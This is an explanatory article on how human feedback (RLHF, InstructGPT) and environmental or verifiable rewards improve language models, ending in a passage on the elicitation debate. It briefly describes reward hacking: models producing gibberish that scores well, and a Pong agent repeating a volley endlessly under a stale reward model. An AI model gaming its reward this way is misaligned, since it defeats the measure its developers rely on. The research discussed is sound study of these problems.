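# Human feedback and environmental feedback as sources of language-model capability

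## How language models are trained, and the two claims at issue

Human feedback and environmental feedback are two kinds of signal that developers use to improve a language model after it has learned to predict text. Human feedback consists of example answers that people write, or their rankings of answers that a model has produced. Environmental feedback comes from the results of the model's output, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. Developers used human feedback to turn the text predictors of 2020 into the assistants of 2022. Since 2025 they have put a growing share of their computing power into environmental feedback. Researchers disagree about how much each has added to what models can do, and about whether environmental feedback can replace human feedback.

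### From continuing text to following instructions

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process produces a completion. In pretraining, developers run the model over web pages, books and code and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Pretraining typically uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

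Pretraining does not involve users or requests. When a base model receives a question, it estimates which text would probably follow that question in documents like those it learned from, and an answer is only one possibility. The standard example comes from OpenAI's post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022). GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, was given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." It continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and then with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction because a line that reads like an exercise often appears in a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model was guessing at the pattern of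 a random webpage. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned, answered the same prompt with a simple explanation of how travellers to the moon photographed it and shared the pictures with everyone on earth.

The failure is little evidence of what GPT-3 had learned about the moon landing. Users could often get a good answer by wording the prompt carefully, for instance by putting a few worked examples first so that an answer became the likely continuation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

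Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more selective body of data. Instruction tuning is any fine-tuning that makes a base model carry out instructions instead of continuing the text. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example answers, usually written by people, and train the model to reproduce the answers. According to RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. The chapter demonstrates SFT by training a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a set of about ten thousand human-written examples. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred training steps it answers the same prompts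 concisely and stops when it has finished. It still generates one token at a time, as Aalto University's *Instruction tuning and RLHF* points out, but training has changed which continuations are likely.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score what the model writes by itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs a text to copy. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which may be a single answer in a chat or, for a model that uses tools, the whole sequence of tool calls and their results. The reward is the attempt's numerical score. The update changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Training repeats this cycle, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on RLOps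 for Large Language Models* that every update changes the attempts the model makes next, so an error in the reward feeds into later learning.

One expression covers most of the methods at issue:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from a collection *D*, *y* is an output of the policy π, and *r* is the reward. The first term is the average reward over the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the policy with a reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between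 the probability the policy gives an output and the probability the reference model gives it. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for differing from the reference model.

To see the effect of β, suppose the reference model writes a working program for some task one time in five, and that a working program gets a reward of 1 and a broken one 0. With β at 1, the best policy succeeds about 40 per cent of the time, because raising the success rate further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. With β at 0.1, the best policy succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

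Developers accept this penalty because rewards are imperfect. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* warns that without it, a model can learn to produce gibberish that still earns a high score. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token towards one particular text, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning applies to the whole response and can mark it as one to avoid. The objective is the same wherever the score comes from. Lambert uses it for human preferences, and Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, use the same expression for mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Update rules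 have changed over the years, and many recent ones compare several attempts at the same prompt, but the dispute between human and environmental feedback is mainly about the reward, *r*.

### Where the reward comes from

The most direct source of feedback is a person who reads and scores each attempt. This is too slow for training at scale, and raters often disagree, especially when an attempt is long and they must work out which step went wrong.

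Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around the bottleneck with a reward model, a second network that estimates, as a numerical score, how much human raters would like an answer. People rank two or more answers to the same prompt rather than scoring them because, as Hugging Face explains, scores that different people assign on an absolute scale are noisy and poorly calibrated. The reward model is then trained to score the preferred answer higher than the other. In the usual formulation, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of zero means an even chance for either answer, and a gap of 2 means a chance of about 88 per cent for the higher one. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of answers that no rater has seen.

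In a common variant, a general-purpose language model acts as the judge. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies this as indirect human feedback because the judge learned from data that people annotated.

A program can also compute the reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, it compares the model's final answer with the stored one; for a coding task, it runs the tests. This is called a verifiable reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) restricts the term to tasks with a definitive truth to compare with, such as mathematics and executable code. For aesthetics and creativity, the reward has to come from preferences of some kind.

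The last source is the outcome of acting in an environment, which may be a database, a web shop, a game or a robot's surroundings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an environment by a transition function, which determines the state that follows an action, and a reward function, which gives that state a value. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that Wang and colleagues discuss, the reward depends on how well the product the model buys matches the instruction it received. Most training of this type uses only success or failure at the end of the episode, although the environment returns an observation after every action. *EnvRL* (2026) proposes learning from those intermediate observations as well.

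Environmental feedback here includes automatic checks and the outcomes of actions, but not scores from people, reward models or language models that judge quality. Usage of the term varies. In 2023, Wang and colleagues listed "RL from Environment Feedback" alongside RLHF, for embodied tasks and shopping. In classical reinforcement learning theory, an environment must change state in response to actions. Lambert lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a separate category because a mathematics problem does not change when the model answers it, but *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* treats such automatic checks as environment feedback. The broader usage suits this dispute better, because the distinction that divides the two sides is whether the score depends on someone's opinion of the answer.

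Using a language model to compare answers with a stored correct answer is a borderline case, but it belongs with the automatic checks because the stored answer still sets the standard. The model decides only whether the two expressions are equivalent, and it can do this better than a rule-based checker. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that a popular rule-based checker often failed to recognise correct answers written as matrices or piecewise functions. In 94 per cent of the 168 cases where the checker disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, human labels matched o3's judgement.

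Descriptions of environmental training often say that it works "without human labels", meaning that no person scores the answers. People still choose the tasks, write the tests, supply the stored answers or build the simulated shop. The phrase alone is not precise enough. Ouyang and colleagues used almost the same words for the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, whose 31,000 prompts came "without any human labels", but every reward in that stage came from a network trained on human rankings. Feedback should therefore count as environmental only if the reward uses no human judgments of answers, whether made directly or imitated by a model.

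How much human work remains varies. In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) first trained a data-analysis agent on tasks drawn from the structure of a database, with no task descriptions from people or models. The later stage of training still used annotated tasks. When these were scarce, an agent that had skipped the first stage needed 8 to 32 times as many of them to match the accuracy that the other agent reached with the smallest number it was given.

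### The two claims

The first claim is that instruction tuning with human feedback gave the largest gain in language capability. Its best-known support is the InstructGPT result, in which raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The second claim is that reinforcement learning from environmental feedback could succeed instruction tuning with human feedback. Neither claim can be tested until "capability", "largest" and "succeed" are defined.

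"Capability" has at least three meanings. It can mean usefulness to users, which researchers measure by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. It can mean accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Or it can mean the range of problems a model can solve at all, however rarely it succeeds. Researchers usually measure this last sense with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem once in fifty independent attempts has a pass@1 of 2 per cent and a pass@100 of about 87 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent, users see a large improvement and its benchmark score rises, but the model could already solve the problem before that training. Such training is called elicitation, because it brings out an ability the model already has rather than giving it a new one.

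Training can improve a model in one of these senses while making it worse in another. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its plain form, lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation while raters' approval rose. The first claim could therefore be true of usefulness and false of the other two senses. The second claim also raises the question of whether training draws more out of the base model or teaches it something new, which Lambert calls the core question about scaling up reinforcement learning.

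"Largest" has a clear meaning only with a comparison and a unit. Pretraining supplies nearly everything that fine-tuning works with, so it makes more sense to compare fine-tuning with other ways of improving a model, including making it bigger, than with pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. Most of the techniques it surveyed, such as teaching a model to use tools or selecting the best of several solutions, had a gain of more than fivefold on the relevant benchmark, and some had a gain of more than twentyfold. This unit does not settle which sense of capability matters, because the same technique can have a large compute-equivalent gain on one test and almost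 none on another.

"Succeed" can mean "replace" or "follow as the main source of further gains". Practice so far fits the second meaning. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage to add to this mix" of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that popularised the method in early 2025, was trained at length on verifiable problems, but Lambert reports that its final stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences. Replacement is a much stronger proposal, because it would require a usable outcome signal for work such as fiction or personal advice, where the main evidence of success at present is that somebody liked the result.

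## The case that human feedback gave the largest gain

Researchers first trained models on human preferences because some tasks had no reward that a program could compute. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. People can recognise a properly scrambled egg but would struggle to define one in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition may well earn a high reward for a bad egg. Many requests to a language model also have results that are easier to judge than to define. The case for human feedback is that, on such requests, tens of thousands of human demonstrations and rankings improved GPT-3 more than making it a hundred times bigger did.

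### From backflips to summaries

In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip with the better behaviour. A neural network trained on their choices provided the agent's reward. The agent and the network learned at the same time, with the agent's latest behaviour supplying new clips and people's comparisons of those clips correcting the network. Christiano and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that works like chess ratings. As in the reward models for text, the gap between two clips' scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other.

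With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder, and results varied from game to game even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level. A simulated robot learned to do backflips with only 900 comparisons to guide it, which took less than an hour to collect.

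People had to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When the network learned only from comparisons collected at the start, the agent sometimes found behaviour that the network scored wrongly. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and the same volley repeated indefinitely.

Two later projects brought the method closer to its present form. An agent exploring at random gives people little worth comparing, so *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had the agent first imitate expert players and then improve on them with a reward model. InstructGPT's training later followed the same order. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied preference learning to text. Models needed very little data to learn to continue a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style, but those trained to summarise were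 essentially "smart copiers" that lifted passages from the source.

The labels caused at least part of the trouble. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) explains that the labellers on the 2019 project liked copied summaries and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. The 2020 team therefore trained its labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked agreement throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). The team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

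They also stopped collecting comparisons continuously and instead sent them out in large batches between rounds of training. This meant the reward model could fall out of date, which had caused the endless volleys in Atari. The KL penalty gave some protection by keeping the new model's summaries similar to those the reward model had learned from.

In summarization, as later with InstructGPT, a small model trained on human feedback did better than a much larger one trained without it. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to copy human summaries. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries and covered more of the post. Controlling for length lowered their preference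 rate against the human summaries by about 5 percentage points, and at 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the prompts OpenAI's customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Nearly half of these prompts asked for a piece of writing, and others asked for ideas, answers, rewrites or conversation. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They chose people who agreed with the researchers' rankings, noticed sensitive content and could write careful answers to difficult prompts.

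Customers seldom gave instructions to a model that did not follow them, so there were few suitable prompts, and the contractors wrote the first ones themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on the contractors' answers and released a trial version in early 2021. The instructions that customers gave this model became the main source of prompts for the later stages.

**Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, nearly 90 per cent of which they had also written. Most answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop, but raters liked its answers better with further training.

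**Rankings.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, by minimising this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

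*x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the answer the contractor preferred, *y_l* is the other answer, and *r_θ* is the score from the reward model with parameters θ. *D* is the collection of comparisons. The function σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the contractor prefers *y_w*. The fraction in front averages over all pairs from one ranking.

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other. Its predicted probability for the contractor's choice is σ(1), or 73 per cent, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If it scored the preferred answer 1 point lower instead, the probability would be 27 per cent and the loss 1.31. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, and it pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other nearly three times as strongly in the second case as in the first. The loss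 depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. OpenAI set the zero point at the average score of the contractors' demonstrations.

Each answer in a ranking appears in several pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also took less computing power because the model processed each answer only once. The reward model predicted about 72 per cent of the choices made by the contractors whose comparisons it was trained on. Contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, which suggests that there was little more to learn from single comparisons.

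**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored the answers. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A further network predicts the score that an answer will get, and PPO makes the tokens of an answer more probable if the answer beats the prediction and less probable if it falls short. It also limits each step: once a token's probability has moved about 20 per cent from its value when the model wrote the answer, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. The model wrote 256,000 answers in all, about eight for each prompt, and training maximised this objective:

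$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}\!\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\!\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The model in training is π_φ^RL, and π^SFT is the model from the demonstration stage. The first bracket contains the reward and the KL penalty. The penalty was mild, with β at 0.02. An answer that had become 1,000 times as probable as under π^SFT lost only 0.14 points. By comparison, a gain of 1 point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, as in the example above.

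The last term is ordinary next-token prediction on samples of GPT-3's pretraining text, *D*_pretrain. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's scores on some academic benchmarks. The coefficient γ, which sets the term's weight, was 27.8, and training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote.

### What raters preferred, and whether the test was fair

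Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline because users already knew that it needed careful prompting, so Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a GPT-3 that received a few worked examples before each request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour searching for good examples, and the team used the set that scored highest on the reward model. Raters still preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time, plus or minus 4 points. In the reward-model formula, the 85 per cent preference over plain GPT-3 corresponds to a score difference of about 1.7, and 71 per cent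 corresponds to about 0.9. An hour or two of work on the prompt therefore closed roughly half the gap.

Raters also answered narrower questions about each output, and these questions left less room for taste. InstructGPT followed explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 and was less likely to attempt the wrong task. On closed tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made up facts in 41 per cent of these outputs and InstructGPT in 21 per cent.

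The contractors who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers used to train InstructGPT also carried out the main evaluation, so they may have favoured the model because it had learned their own preferences. OpenAI therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they had learned from.

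This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had only learned the habits of 40 people, but the second group came from the same two companies as the first. Most of the raters who answered a survey were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The raters were not the customers who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what those customers wanted.

A similar objection is that the prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for an early InstructGPT model and so phrased them as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these set up a pattern for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after the second name. The results did not change significantly, although the final version of InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This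 is better evidence than the main test, because these customers had adapted their prompts to GPT-3.

Both sets of prompts still came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The results show a large gain in usefulness for the writing and question-answering that these customers wanted in 2021. In January 2022, OpenAI was confident enough in the results to make InstructGPT models the default in its API, the service through which developers use its models.

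### What the gain cost

Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, fine-tuning it on demonstrations took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning stage took 60. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Together, the two fine-tuning stages used 1.8 per cent as much compute as pretraining. The researchers concluded that, at least for their customers' requests, further work on fine-tuning was a better investment than a larger model.

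Davidson and colleagues estimate a much lower share, 0.31 per cent. They count the tokens in the demonstrations and in the model's own answers, but not the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the last stage. OpenAI used eight examples of that text for each of 256,000 answers, or about 4 billion tokens if every example fills GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. That is 1.4 per cent of the 300 billion tokens used in pretraining, enough to explain nearly all of the difference. Neither figure includes the contractors' pay.

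The saving in compute was even larger for the small model. All the GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so pretraining one with 1.3 billion parameters would have taken about 27 petaflop/s-days, less than a hundredth of the total for the largest. That figure leaves out the network that supplied the small model's reward, which had 6 billion parameters and would have taken about 125 petaflop/s-days to pretrain. With both included, the small InstructGPT still needed only about one twenty-fourth of the pretraining compute of the model it beat.

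### How large a gain in compute terms

The strongest evidence that human feedback gave the largest gain comes from Davidson and colleagues, who compared InstructGPT with other ways of improving a trained model. They estimate InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900 for instruction following, and give 5 to 30 as the typical range for the techniques in their survey.

| Technique | Where the gain appears | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining |
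|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and RLHF (InstructGPT) | Raters' preferences | More than 3,900 | 0.31% |
| Training on cleaned scientific text, then taking the most common of many answers (Minerva) | Two mathematics benchmarks | More than 2,000 | About 10% |
| Looking up similar text in a database | One next-word prediction dataset | More than 43 | Under 3.3% |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained checker | Mathematics word problems | More than 26 | About 0.05% |
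| Putting worked examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | More than 26 | None |
| Training on self-written coding puzzles with solutions that ran correctly | Coding puzzles | More than 22 | About 0.04% |
| Teaching the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Several reasoning benchmarks | More than 9 | None |

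The coding puzzles are the closest example in the table to environmental feedback. A model wrote puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the model trained on the correct ones. The gain of more than 22 was good for 2023, but far smaller than 3,900.

The figure of 3,900 comes from a chart in the InstructGPT paper that shows how often raters preferred each model to a common baseline. The GPT-3 models all trained on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio between two models' sizes is also the ratio between their training compute. The 175-billion-parameter model is about 130 times the size of the 1.3-billion model and about 30 times the size of the 6-billion model. Davidson and colleagues concluded from the chart that fine-tuning on demonstrations gave a larger gain over a well-prompted GPT-3 than a 30-fold increase in size did, and that RLHF gave a larger gain over fine-tuning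 than a 130-fold increase did. They multiplied 30 by 130 to get 3,900.

Each factor is a lower bound, because the smaller model had already beaten the largest one available. Their product, 3,900, is less certain. The second factor means that a 1.3-billion-parameter model with RLHF does at least as well as a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The product also assumes that this 175-billion-parameter model would match a prompted GPT-3 thirty times its size. Such a model would have had more than 5 trillion parameters, and nobody had trained one. Davidson and colleagues themselves suspect that the gain from combined techniques is usually well below the product of the separate gains.

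The paper is also inconsistent about the arithmetic. A footnote to the same passage multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520 but gives no source for the 4, which may be the approximate ratio between the 6-billion and 1.3-billion models. The safest figure is a gain above 130, because the 1.3-billion InstructGPT beat the 175-billion GPT-3 directly, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. That is still several times the top of the typical range.

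InstructGPT's first place also depends on how one estimates the other gains. For most techniques, Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had data from only one paper, so they usually reported only the gain that a direct comparison between two models could support. When they fitted a curve to Minerva's results and extrapolated, its gain on one mathematics benchmark was 1.2 million. They rejected this as implausible, but the 3,900 estimate for InstructGPT also relies on extrapolating beyond any model that existed.

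Such estimates can be unstable. The original estimate for step-by-step reasoning, a gain of about 9, came from models trained on too little text for their size, which makes extra size look less useful than it is. A second set of models, probably better trained and tested on mostly less mathematical tasks, gave gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks and no meaningful estimate on the eighth. The GPT-3 comparison may have the same weakness as the original estimate, since its largest model trained on no more text than its smallest.

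Davidson and colleagues call the preference measure "overly optimistic" because the reinforcement learning stage optimised directly for raters' approval. They found no gain on many standard language benchmarks, but report gains above 130 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on two summarisation datasets. These three results are weaker support than they seem. In human ratings on TruthfulQA, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. For the two summarisation datasets, the InstructGPT paper prints the same score for every model, to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

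The summarisation scores also show how a modest improvement can produce a very large ratio. The paper scores summaries from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference text. GPT-3 scored 0.182 with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.196 with 175 billion, so 130 times the compute added 0.014. The small InstructGPT scored 0.214, which is 0.032 more than the small GPT-3. When scale helps so little, any technique that helps somewhat more gets an enormous compute-equivalent gain. The same applies to following instructions, where extra size had done little to make GPT-3 answer a request instead of continuing it. A figure in the hundreds or thousands is good evidence that human feedback provided something that more pretraining did not, but it does not mean that InstructGPT had the general ability of a model trained with thousands of times more compute.

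## The case that human feedback brought out abilities the model already had

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found difficult to reach through prompting. The company reasoned that fine-tuning had little opportunity to teach the model anything new, because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining. According to this elicitation view of human feedback, the model gains its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects how they appear.

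The small share of compute is only suggestive evidence for this view, since a little training might still teach a particular skill. If the view is right, a base model should do about as well as a fine-tuned one whenever the prompt makes clear what kind of answer to give, and a small amount of fine-tuning should make such prompts unnecessary.

### Weak and strong versions

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known statement of this view, under the name "superficial alignment hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (here, fine-tuning a model to serve its users) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with them.

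Lambert defends elicitation but rejects the word "superficial". His 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then improve the aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. Post-training, which is everything after the bulk of pretraining, can likewise produce large gains from much the same base model. Lambert's own team raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged. Lambert's view is compatible with the claim that human feedback gave the largest gain, because bringing out a hidden ability can greatly improve a model.

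*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that pretraining sets the true ceiling on performance and no later training can elicit a capability the model did not acquire there. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. This may be a sensible working rule, but it makes the elicitation account hard to refute, because pretraining data contain some trace of almost any skill that people write about.

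### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the most direct comparison. OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model and the same model after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams, from university admission tests to a sommelier's theory paper. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, adds that RLHF lowers exam performance unless developers actively work to prevent it.

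The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Its score rose from 58.3 to 71.7 per cent in AP Chemistry, for example, and fell from 90.0 to 76.7 per cent in AP Microeconomics. Single exams are too short for such differences to mean much. The AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, has 25 questions, so the RLHF model's rise from 20 to 32 per cent came from three more correct answers. The average across all the exams is better evidence, and makes a large general gain in exam knowledge unlikely.

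However, the prompts already drew out much of the base model's ability. OpenAI put worked examples from a similar exam, with explanations, before each question. Its sample prompt for art history is laid out as an answer key, with five solved problems followed by the new one, so even a base model will continue with an explanation and an answer. This design is good for testing whether RLHF added knowledge, because it gives both models the same format to follow, but it cannot measure how much RLHF helps a person who simply asks a question. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that the base model needs prompt engineering "to even know that it should answer the questions." It also acknowledged that the two models were hard to compare fairly on free-response questions, where its method probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

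TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, gave a different result. OpenAI found the GPT-4 base model only slightly better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, but saw large improvements after RLHF. Worked examples did not produce the same gain in the base model, so format alone cannot explain it. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the tempting wrong answer is the proverb that you can't. A model trained to predict text would tend to favour the proverb, even if its training data also contained the facts about dogs. RLHF probably changed which of the two answers the model gave. That would still be elicitation, but a kind that a few examples in a prompt could not achieve. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had appeared in the RLHF data, so the gain could also have come from training on the test questions.

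OpenAI reports that post-training with human feedback also made the model considerably less well calibrated on a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Before post-training, when the model gave an answer a probability of 80 per cent, the answer was right about 80 per cent of the time.

### The alignment tax

If fine-tuning affected only style, it should leave other abilities unchanged, but InstructGPT got worse at some tasks as its behaviour improved on others. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". The table gives their results for models with 175 billion parameters on three tests: SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage; DROP, whose questions also require steps such as counting or subtraction; and translation from French to English. Higher scores are better.

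| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

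Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage recovered all of the lost performance on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, it recovered only about 15 per cent of the lost performance on DROP. The final model scored 33.3 on DROP with examples and 15.2 without them. It had kept most of the ability but no longer showed it unless prompted with examples. Part of the decline may come from the scoring, which compares the words of an answer with a short reference, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses marks.

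The results for RLHF without pretraining text are harder to reconcile with the elicitation view. Even with worked examples, the model trained this way scored below GPT-3 on all three tests. In trials with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty to a hundred times its usual strength, but SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered. The experiments do not show whether the model had lost the ability to do these tasks or had only become much less likely to do them, but in either case training on human preferences had changed more than the format of its answers.

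Some scores rose, including the one on RTE, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. With worked examples, the final model scored 76.5 per cent on RTE and GPT-3 scored 61.4. Most of the paper's other language-understanding scores with worked examples changed by less than three points in either direction.

### How few examples are enough

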